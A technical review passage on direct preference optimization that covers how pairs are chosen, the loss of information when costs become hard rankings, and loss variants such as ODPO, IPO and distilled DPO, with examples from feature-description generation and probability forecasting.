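SAEExplainer scored best or tied for best in 32 of 36 comparisons, which covered six measures at two layers in each of three target models. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, its input score was 84.3, while Claude and GPT-5 both scored 86.3. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, its output score was 38.3, below GPT-5's 40.0 and not far above the 33.3 expected from guessing. The other two losses were on the measure of how little the feature responds to texts meant not to activate it.

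Generative accuracy closely resembles the training score. For both, a language model writes texts from the description, and the score depends on the target model's activation on those texts. He et al. used different prompts for training and testing, which guards against overfitting to one prompt but not against descriptions that suit this kind of test in general. The output score is more independent because it measures how the feature affects the model's writing, and SAEExplainer's gains on it were smaller. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, SAEExplainer beat the default descriptions by 24.5 points on generative accuracy and by 6.7 on the output score.

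SAEExplainer also did best in a test with people. Three annotators read a description and guessed which of two similar texts activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's defaults. So the improvement is probably real, though smaller than it appears from generative accuracy.

To measure the effect of each stage, He and colleagues tested the explainer after the warm-up, after the first round and after the second, again at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The first round raised generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5, and the second round improved all three again. For one feature, the warmed-up model wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the test sentences written from this description activated the feature strongly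 enough. After the first round, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the test sentences activated the feature strongly enough. After the second, it also mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of them did. The comparison doesn't show how much of the second round's gain came from new samples and how much from further training with a new reference model.

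SAEExplainer still needs labels for its warm-up. They can be poor, since it starts from the default descriptions, which it later beats by 46.1 to 21.0. It needs the warm-up because the pairs come from the generator's own samples, so a good description can enter a pair only if the generator sometimes writes one. If a good description has a probability of 0.01, only about 6% of batches of six contain one. He and colleagues found that using 10,000 features for the warm-up and the same 5,000 for both DPO rounds worked better than using a different 5,000 for each of the three stages. This suggests that a thorough warm-up matters more than new inputs in the second round, although the experiment changed both at once.

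### Which inputs to keep

Discarding near-ties is more important with hard labels than with soft ones. With soft labels, an input whose outputs all have the same score does no harm, because its pairs start with a weight of zero. With hard labels, every pair starts with a weight of one half, however small the gap. If two descriptions score 40.1 and 40.0, their order may be due to chance in the four texts that the language model wrote, yet the pair affects the generator as much as any other.

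Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure the spread across all pairs of sampled outputs by turning each difference in reward into a preference probability with the logistic function and taking the variance of these probabilities. The variance is 0 if all outputs are equally good and cannot exceed 0.25. They also prove that the DPO gradient for an input is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance when it is computed from the generator's own implicit rewards. As stated, the bound can't hold for hard labels at the start of training, because the implicit rewards and their variance are then zero but the gradient generally is not. The experiments support their method better than the theorem does.

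They trained separate models on the half of the inputs with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half, then tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the UltraFeedback prompts, this win rate was 36.2% for the top half, 34.8% for the bottom half and 34.9% for the random half. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 32.5% for the top half and 28.2% for the bottom. With human labels, training on the top tenth of the inputs gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. The gains are modest, but training on a tenth of the data saves a lot of compute.

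Selecting inputs by variance also gave win rates one to two points higher than selecting them by the gap between the best and worst outputs, a method close to the one He and colleagues used. A likely reason is that the gap depends on only the two extreme samples, while the variance uses every sample.

Any such filter changes which inputs the generator learns from. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so a problem gives no pair if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This excluded roughly half the problems in each batch. The expected cost still averages over all inputs, including those too hard for any sampled output to succeed, but a single round of DPO does not train the generator directly on those hard inputs. New samples from an improved generator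 can give pairs for some of them.

### Good chosen outputs or wide gaps

A pair can have a wide gap because the chosen output is very good or because the rejected one is very bad. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two effects. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt and trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on different pairs of these answers. On UltraFeedback, with the worst answer always rejected, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best. With the best answer always chosen, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% depending on which answer they rejected.

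In a second experiment, they kept the gap nearly constant and raised the average reward of the chosen answers by 2.2 points in one comparison and 3.0 in another. The win rate rose by 8.7 and 7.1 points. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap by 1.6 and 3.2 points, using rejected answers with lower rewards, the win rate rose by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. In these data, adding a point of reward to the chosen answer raised the win rate several times as much as taking a point from the rejected one.

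They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen outputs and $\pi_l$ that of rejected outputs. If the two outputs in a pair are independent draws, the minimiser of the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The rule for making pairs acts as a reward function, because an output gains probability if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen outputs limit how good the generator can become. If beta is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the generator learns exactly the distribution of chosen outputs. But most people use a smaller beta. At 0.1, an output that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling, so the generator can become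 much better than the average chosen output. In the formula, doubling $\pi_w$ has the same effect as halving $\pi_l$, so the formula doesn't establish that the chosen outputs matter more. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a generator can go far beyond the chosen outputs. In their simplest experiment, the score is the number of bold section headings in an answer, and the starting model averaged 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO with three headings in both answers hardly changed it. The model learned the direction of improvement from the difference between the answers, even though both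 were worse than what it already wrote. The result is also a warning, because hard labels teach the model that more headings are better but not how many are enough.

The effect also appears on ordinary tasks. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about as capable as Tülu-3-8B-SFT itself, and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 pairs, which rely on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as judge. In 21 datasets made from Qwen models of different sizes, performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but only until they were as good as the model's own. Pairing the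 largest Qwen model with the next two sizes down made the trained model worse, perhaps because DPO was lowering the probability of answers better than the model's own.

Both groups started from the same model, and their results are more compatible than their conclusions. On AlpacaEval 2, training on weak pairs gave Geng and colleagues a score of 36.1. Pan and colleagues scored almost the same, 36.5, by choosing the best answer over the worst, but Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts. Chosen outputs therefore don't have to be very good if there are many pairs with a clear gap between the chosen and rejected outputs. For someone with a cost function, the most useful finding is that a generator can improve on its own best samples, since often no stronger model is available.

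*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the models that write the two outputs from the gap within a single pair. Geng and colleagues relied on the first gap, labelling the larger model's answer as the better one in every pair, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. A cost function measures the gap within each pair directly, so it can be used to remove pairs that this rule mislabels.

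### Which output to reject, and how many to sample

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the obvious rule, choosing the best sample and rejecting the worst, stops working as the number of samples grows. They drew between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four models and scored them with a reward model. Results did not improve steadily with more samples, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct they declined.

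To find a better rule, they picked seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained a model on each of the 21 pairings. The best results came from choosing an answer at or near the top and rejecting one about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairs with a narrow gap in reward did badly. For example, choosing the answer two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one at one standard deviation above gave only 34.6%. Pairing the best with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, which suggests that the model learns little from the very worst answers because they are too easy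 to tell from the best.

The final rule pairs the best of all the samples, as the preferred output, with the worst of five random ones, as the rejected output. The worst of five is meant to approximate a reward two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed rewards it lies on average only 1.2 below, compared with about 2.7 for the worst of 200. The rejected output's exact position therefore probably matters less than avoiding the extreme. With this rule, results improved up to 100 samples for all four models and up to 200 for three of them. However, the benefit is small for the extra sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples, while an earlier study had reported 48.2% by pairing the best of five samples with the worst.

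These findings seem to conflict with SAEExplainer's use of hard negatives. In the example with scores from 40 to 0, the rejected description scored 33, well above the average of the six, and Xiao and colleagues found that models learn little from such pairs. That finding may not apply to descriptions, because they are short and a few words can decide whether they work, while two chat answers differ in many ways. He and colleagues did not vary the rejected description in their ablations, so their success doesn't show that the hard negative helped.

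They tried 2, 6 and 10 descriptions per feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B. Generative accuracy rose with each increase, but the output score fell. Their explanation is that a larger pool makes it easier to find a description that evokes an extreme activation, often by naming a narrow trigger, and that such a description covers less of what the feature does. Drawing more samples therefore optimises the cost function more strongly, which can worsen qualities it doesn't measure.

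### Fresh and old samples

As the generator trains, its outputs gradually stop resembling the pairs sampled before training. Some rejected outputs then contain mistakes the generator no longer makes, and the chosen outputs may be worse than its current ones. Step 7 corrects this but requires more sampling and scoring.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the samples while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the model scored 47.4% before this training and 53.7% after DPO on samples from the starting model. Refreshing the samples after every update raised the score to 58.7%, and refreshing them every 100 updates raised it to 58.9%. For chat, a reward model scored the samples and GPT-4o judged the results. The length-controlled win rate was 39.4% with samples from the starting model, 61.1% with new samples every ten updates and 62.8%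 with new samples after every update. Refreshing every 100 updates was unstable on this task. Occasional refreshing gives most of the benefit and allows sampling and scoring to run in parallel with training.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, found the same in mathematics with two smaller models. The chosen outputs were either solutions written by experts or solutions the model wrote after being shown the correct answer. Regenerating the pairs during training raised the share of problems solved within four attempts by 4.5 to 14.9 percentage points across all eight comparisons. The model's own solutions did better than the experts' in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on the harder problem set with regenerated pairs, where expert solutions led by 53.6% to 50.2%.

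Expert solutions also gave a deceptively low loss. The probability of a very unlikely text can increase by a large factor and still be very low. If training raises it from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-40}$ and leaves the rejected output's probability unchanged, the margin at a beta of 0.1 is 4.6 and the loss is only 0.01, but in practice the model will still never write the text. This is a reason to take chosen outputs from the generator itself where possible. Zhou and colleagues' method for producing good ones needs a known final answer, so it could suit the reasoning behind a forecast whose outcome is known, but not the description of a feature.

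Even a few outputs from the current model can help. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with pairs whose rejected outputs came from the current model, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen outputs and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. They also prove that if the chosen outputs stay fixed and all the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs.

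Repeated sampling has side effects. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, the answers grew longer over time because the reward model scored longer answers higher. In the mathematics experiments, the generator's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens in every run with refreshed samples. The run with old samples showed no such change, but it was measured on text from the starting model, which could not have revealed one. Losing variety eventually interferes with making pairs, because a generator that gives nearly the same output every time leaves no pairs to compare.

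## What is lost when costs are reduced to a ranking?

A hard label records only which of two outputs has the lower cost, so any change to the cost function that keeps the outputs in the same order produces the same pairs. A designer could double every cost or replace it with its rank, and DPO would train the same generator.

The optimum of the penalised objective depends on the size of the costs. In the example with outputs A, B and C, costs of 2, 1 and 0 make C the most probable output at the optimum, at 0.53. If B cost 0.1 instead of 1, B would be the most probable, at 0.50 against 0.37 for C, because it would be nearly as good as C and the reference model favours it over C. The hard labels are the same in both cases, so no training method that uses only the labels can determine which optimum is correct.

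A ranking is enough to identify the lowest-cost output when the costs are exact. The designer needs the sizes of the costs to decide how far the generator should move from the reference model, and to compare outputs whose costs vary by chance.

### A loss with no minimum

With a hard label, the DPO loss on a pair whose implicit rewards differ by a margin $m$ is $-\log \sigma(m)$. This is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The loss falls as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. For A, B and C, the total loss approaches zero only as C's probability approaches 1, whatever the value of beta.

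Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one output always beats another, its log-odds of winning are infinite, which drives the loser's optimal probability to zero however heavily the KL penalty is weighted. They trained a generator with three possible outputs for 18,000 steps on one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top output at every value of beta they tried. For A, B and C at a beta of 1, that result is worse on the penalised objective than no training.

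Human labels have the same problem when each pair is labelled only once. Even if 80% of people would prefer the first output, a single annotator's label looks like a preference of 100%. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that most preference data have only one label per pair, and that models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Beta can then slow the approach to the degenerate solution but can't change where training ends up.

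In practice, people stop training long before that, and SAEExplainer still produced good descriptions with hard labels. But much of the limit on how far the model moves from the reference model then comes from the number of steps and the learning rate, rather than from beta as in the derivation. Anyone using hard labels should therefore measure the KL divergence during training instead of relying on beta to limit it.

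### Ranking forecasts by their distance from the outcome

Forecasting is a natural use for a cost function because nobody can write down the ideal reasoning about an election in advance, but anyone can score a forecast once the result is known. The usual cost is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probability.

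Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used DPO for this task. They gave two 14-billion-parameter models questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with a summary of the news on each. Each model wrote out its reasoning and a forecast, then tried up to four more times until it produced a different forecast. This gave pairs for 9,427 questions, and the reasoning whose forecast was closer to the outcome became the chosen output. If the event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 4% was chosen over one of 8%. Beta was 0.1, and performance levelled off after four or five passes through the data.

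The test set was 2,300 questions that resolved after all the training questions. As a control, Turtel and colleagues trained each model on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels.

| Model | Training | Mean Brier score | Scores above 0.5 | Scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | None | 0.221 | 7.3% | 21.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | Random labels | 0.214 | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | True labels | 0.200 | 8.9% | 35.7% |
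| DeepSeek-R1 14B | None | 0.212 | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Random labels | 0.212 | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | True labels | 0.197 | 8.5% | 32.8% |

Both models improved significantly on their untrained versions and on the controls, and came close to the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. The gain over the controls shows that the improvement came from the outcomes and not merely from further training on forecasting text. Phi-4 improved slightly even with random labels. Turtel and colleagues suggest that it learned from the news, since its training data ended earlier, but with standard errors of 0.004 the difference may be due to chance.

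Both large errors and near-perfect forecasts became more common (last two columns). A score above 0.5 means the model gave the wrong outcome a probability of more than 71%, and a score below 0.05 means it gave the right outcome a probability of more than about 78%. The trained models therefore made more confident forecasts, and were right often enough for their scores to improve overall.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

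Squaring the error has no effect on Turtel and colleagues' training, although they remark that it is why the Brier score discourages overconfidence. For any one question, squared error and absolute error rank two forecasts the same way, and the label records only the ranking.

This suggests a possible reason for the extra large errors, though it is an inference from the way the labels were made and not an explanation that Turtel and colleagues give. Suppose there are many questions that the model can't tell apart, and the event happens in 30% of them. The best forecast is 30%. Compare it with a forecast of 5%:

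| Outcome | How often | Brier score of 5% | Brier score of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Event happens | 30% | 0.9025 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.273 | 0.21 |

The 5% forecast wins 70% of the comparisons by 0.09 each and loses 30% of them by 0.41 each, so its average cost is higher, but DPO counts the wins and losses without their sizes. The lower of any two forecasts wins 70% of the time, whatever the gap between them, so 0% beats 5% even though its expected score is worse, at 0.30. The labels therefore push forecasts towards 0%, or towards 100% when the true chance is above 50%.

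The push can be strong. If these two forecasts were the only possible ones, the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. At a beta of 0.1, that margin would multiply the odds of forecasting 5% rather than 30% by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800.

The labels can't be used to tell a sound scoring rule from an unsound one. The plain distance $|p - o|$ produces the same pairs as the Brier score, but it rewards overconfidence, which the Brier score penalises. Under plain distance, the expected cost would be 0.32 for the 5% forecast and 0.42 for the 30% forecast, and the best forecast would be 0%.

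A model can still improve for a while under such labels. If its forecasts start too close to 50%, the ranking moves them in the right direction but doesn't indicate where to stop. For example, if the model starts by answering 50% when the true chance is 30%, its Brier score improves as the answer falls to 30%, then worsens, and is worse than at the start once the answer drops below 10%.

The results in the table fit this account but do not prove it. A forecaster who learns to tell likely events from unlikely ones will also make more confident forecasts, and some of those will be badly wrong even if the probabilities are accurate. Repetition may also have contributed, since the models saw every question four or five times and could have memorised outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a drift towards 0% and 100% as a general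 risk of training on outcomes for too long, and suggests stopping training early.

The problem also occurs outside forecasting. Suppose that texts written from one feature description always produce an activation of 50, while texts written from another produce 60 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second description wins most comparisons, although its average activation is only 36.

### Training on the size of the error

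A later experiment by the same group gives better evidence that discarding the size of cost differences leads to extreme forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as a reward for reinforcement learning. One of their methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for each input, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with a version that leaves out the division.

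With only two outputs in a group, the division removes the size of the gap. The better output always gets $+1$ and the worse $-1$, as with a hard label. In the example above, the 5% forecast would get an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training would favour it. Without the division, its average is $-0.03$, and training would favour the 30% forecast. Turtel and colleagues sampled four forecasts per question, which preserves some of the relative spacing within a question but loses the overall scale.

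With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Both models saw each question once, so memorisation over repeated passes can't explain the difference. Turtel and colleagues attribute it to the division, which shrinks the rare large penalties that teach a model not to be overconfident. But without the division, the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

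They then trained on about 110,000 questions, with additional checks to penalise gibberish. The version without the division lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 and the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.054. Expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. In a smaller comparison on 10,000 questions, with DPO among the baselines, a reinforcement learning method that also keeps the size of the reward did best on both measures. That result doesn't isolate the effect of using rankings, because the reinforcement learning method also used fresh samples.

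Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, provide another test, although they did not design it as one. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scoring rules in turn, leaving out both the division and the KL penalty so that only the rule determined the reward. Under all five rules, a higher forecast scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. Hard labels made from any of them would therefore be identical. The trained models nevertheless differed:

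| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. But the last model's calibration error is about twice that of the others, even though the true probability is the best answer under every rule. The size of the penalties affects what a model learns in limited training, as well as what it would eventually learn.

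Other recent forecasting systems also learn from the score itself. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score to train Qwen3-32B. The model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses one minus the Brier score as the reward for a system that searches for evidence before it forecasts.

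### Putting the size back into DPO

A designer can train on pairs and still use the size of the cost difference. The cost gap $g$ is the rejected output's cost minus the chosen output's. Several modified losses use $g$, or at least stop the margin from growing without limit.

**Soft labels.** The simplest change is to return to the soft labels of the derivation, with a scale $s$ that sets how quickly they approach certainty:

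$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sigma(g/s)\log \sigma(m) - \sigma(-g/s)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The best margin is then $g/s$, which is finite, so beta limits the drift again.

The scale $s$ needs to be chosen carefully when costs vary by chance. In the forecasting example with $s = 1$, the average label for 5% over 30% is 0.485, just under half, so DPO correctly favours 30%. With $s = 0.05$, the average label is 0.596 and DPO favours 5% again, because the logistic function flattens out and a loss of 0.41 doesn't move the label much further from one half than a win of 0.09 does. A smaller beta can offset a larger $s$, so a large $s$ with a small beta is safer for such costs than the reverse.

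**Regression on the gap.** Fisch and colleagues take the shortcut that the derivation left open and fit the margin to the gap directly, a method they call distilled DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = (m - g)^2$$

They prove, without using the Bradley-Terry model, that with full coverage the minimiser is the optimum of the penalised objective. Their theorem assumes a fixed reward for each output, but the method also handles random rewards well, because squared error is lowest at the average. In the forecasting example, the fitted margin for 5% over 30% is $-0.0625$, exactly the difference in expected Brier score. If the generator writes both outputs of every pair, the first training step is also exactly in the direction of the score-function gradient, which soft labels only approximate.

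**An offset.** Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the hard label but require a larger margin for a larger gap. Their method, ODPO, usually takes the offset from the logarithm of the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \alpha \log g)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, ODPO gives a pair with gap $g$ a weight of $g/(1+g)$ at the start of training. A gap of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.09 and a gap of 2 gets 0.67, whereas DPO gives both 0.5. This weighting is enough to favour the 30% forecast, but using the gap itself as the offset, without the logarithm, is not. With either offset, if one output always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. ODPO therefore restores some information about the size of the gap but does not restore the limit on drift.

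**A fixed target.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed the opposite compromise, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \big(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

IPO gives every pair the same finite target, so beta works as intended, but the size of the cost gap has no effect. At a beta of 1, with all three pairs equally common, A, B and C end up with probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, whatever their costs are. In the forecasting example, IPO favours 5%. Fisch and colleagues also note that if the data contain only C over B and B over A, IPO puts C ahead of A by a margin of 1. Adding direct comparisons in which C beats A reduces that margin to 0.67, although they should make C's superiority more certain.

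Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C-3DPO* that these methods are all classifiers that differ in their labels and loss functions. IPO corresponds to a constant soft label of $\sigma(1/2)$, or 0.62. They argue that the soft label, rather than the squared loss, makes the KL penalty effective again. Conservative DPO gets the same benefit by combining a constant soft label, such as 0.9, with the ordinary DPO loss. However, a constant label is the same whether the gap in cost between two outputs is wide or narrow.

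| Method | Best margin when the costs are exact | Uses the size of the gap | Favoured forecast when the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | Unlimited | No | 5% |
| Soft labels from the gap | $g/s$ | Yes | 30%, if $s$ is large enough |
| Distilled DPO | $g$ | Yes | 30% |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | Unlimited | Yes | 30% |
| IPO | 0.5 | No | 5% |

### How much the repairs help

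Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on tasks where the reward function was known, as it is for a designer who has a cost function. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier, and identified the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence from the reference model. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. In a second task, with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO nearly halved the toxicity of a model's text, while DPO barely changed it. DPO came closer to ODPO with 10,000 pairs, so the sizes of the reward differences seem to help most when data are scarce.

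On summaries of Reddit posts, where the scores came from people, ODPO's advantage was less clear. It won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts, only the 62% figure is clearly different from an even split.

The experiments on distilled DPO are less informative about known costs, because Fisch and colleagues first had to learn a reward model from the preference labels. On summarisation data in which they had made shorter summaries win too often, distilled DPO beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data it tied with DPO, each winning 48.2% of direct comparisons. The case for regression on an exact cost therefore rests mainly on the theorem.

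Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared several kinds of label in one setting. Their method, DP3O, first trains a separate preference model on the hard labels. It then trains the generator with a mixture of the hard label and the preference model's probability $\hat p$ that the chosen output wins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p\big)\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

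When $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO, and when $\alpha$ is 0, only the soft label counts. In a controlled experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward, both for labelling pairs and for judging results. The generator was the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The win rate in the table is the average of the win rates against the starting model's outputs and against the chosen outputs in the data.

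| Method | Labels | Win rate | Gain in reward | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Constant soft label | 54.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| DPO | Hard | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Distilled DPO | Learned reward gap | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | Learned soft label mixed with hard | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Hard, on new samples | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

Conservative DPO did worse than DPO and DP3O did better, so softening the labels helped only when the softened labels carried information about the pair. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but DP3O's win rate was almost five points lower, although it took 42% less time. Iterative DPO used hard labels throughout, so in this experiment new samples raised the win rate more than knowing the size of the difference within each pair. With larger models on AlpacaEval 2, DP3O had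 a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, at 17.6% against 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. IPO scored 11.8% and 14.4%, so a finite target alone doesn't guarantee a better model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that IPO, like DPO, made models worse at mathematics and common-sense questions unrelated to the preference data.

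DP3O can recover how much better one output is than another from hard labels only because the labels in the experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which the size of that difference determines how often the better output wins. In the forecasting example, the preference model would learn that 5% beats 30% with probability 0.7, and the error would remain. A designer with a cost function can skip the preference model and compute $\hat p$ from the cost gap. The mixture still needs caution, because with $s = 1$ in the forecasting example, giving the hard labels a weight of more than about 7% makes 5% the favourite again.

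### When a ranking is the better choice

A ranking does not depend on the units in which costs are measured. The gap between the Dart feature's two descriptions was 135.54, while other features' activations may never exceed 10. Training on that raw gap in distilled DPO with a beta of 0.1 would require the log of the probability ratio between the two descriptions to change by 1,355, which would badly damage the model. Soft labels with $s = 1$ would be no better than hard ones, because even a gap of 10 gives a label of 0.99995.

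Rankings also limit the damage from a faulty scorer. Suppose the true gap between two outputs is 1, but in 1% of pairs the scorer wrongly adds 1,000 to one of the two costs, chosen at random. Only about 0.5% of the hard labels are then wrong. The average gap over 100 pairs, which regression relies on, has a standard error of about 10, ten times the true gap. In the forecasting example, by contrast, the rare large costs are real and the designer wants the model to avoid them. The choice between rankings and regression therefore depends on whether extreme costs are real or measurement errors.

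Ordinary noise is a weaker reason to discard the sizes. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the win rates were 59.6% for DP3O, 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for iterative DPO. When they flipped 45%, the rates were 39.9%, 37.6% and 11.3%. Iterative DPO fell the most because it kept training on confident labels from a preference model that had learned very little.

Some scores are meaningful only as a ranking. A judge model that rates biographies from 1 to 10 may reliably give the better one a higher mark, but the step from 8 to 9 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 3 to 4. Amini and colleagues' results suggest that compressing the gaps between such scores can work better than using them in full or ignoring them. Their film-review models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the gap, but only at a divergence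 of about 1 when the offset was the gap itself.

For feature descriptions, a reasonable compromise would be to divide each score by the best score for the same feature and compute soft labels from the result. A description that scores 33 when the best scores 40 would then have a gap of 0.18, and one that scores 0 would have a gap of 1, whatever the feature's usual range of activations. This changes the objective slightly, because features with weak activations count as much as those with strong activations, but the designer of a catalogue of descriptions probably wants that.

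## Does a lower DPO loss mean a lower expected cost?

Under the conditions of the derivation, the generator with the lowest DPO loss also has the lowest penalised expected cost. However, not every fall in the loss during training brings a fall in the cost. This second point matters more in practice because training normally stops well short of the optimum.

### A better loss with a worse generator

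DPO would need the property that Zhang and Ranganath (2025) call win rate-correspondence in *Preference learning made easy*. Improving an objective with this property always improves the generator's win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the starting model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that DPO lacks it, for two reasons.

The first is that the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the data, while the win rate averages over what the generator writes now. The loss therefore doesn't limit how often the generator writes an output that never appears in the pairs, such as C in the earlier coverage example. Sampling the pairs from the starting model doesn't prevent this if that model almost never writes a terrible output that the generator later writes often.

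Fresh samples remove this problem but not the other one. In Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample, one output of each pair comes from the generator as it currently is and the other from the starting model, and the labels are exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. There are three possible outputs. The strong one beats the mediocre one 90% of the time, and the mediocre one beats the poor one 60% of the time. These probabilities correspond to costs of 0, 2.20 and 2.60. With beta at 1, two candidate generators compare as follows:

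| Generator | Strong | Mediocre | Poor | DPO loss | Win rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 2.14 |
| First candidate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.686 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
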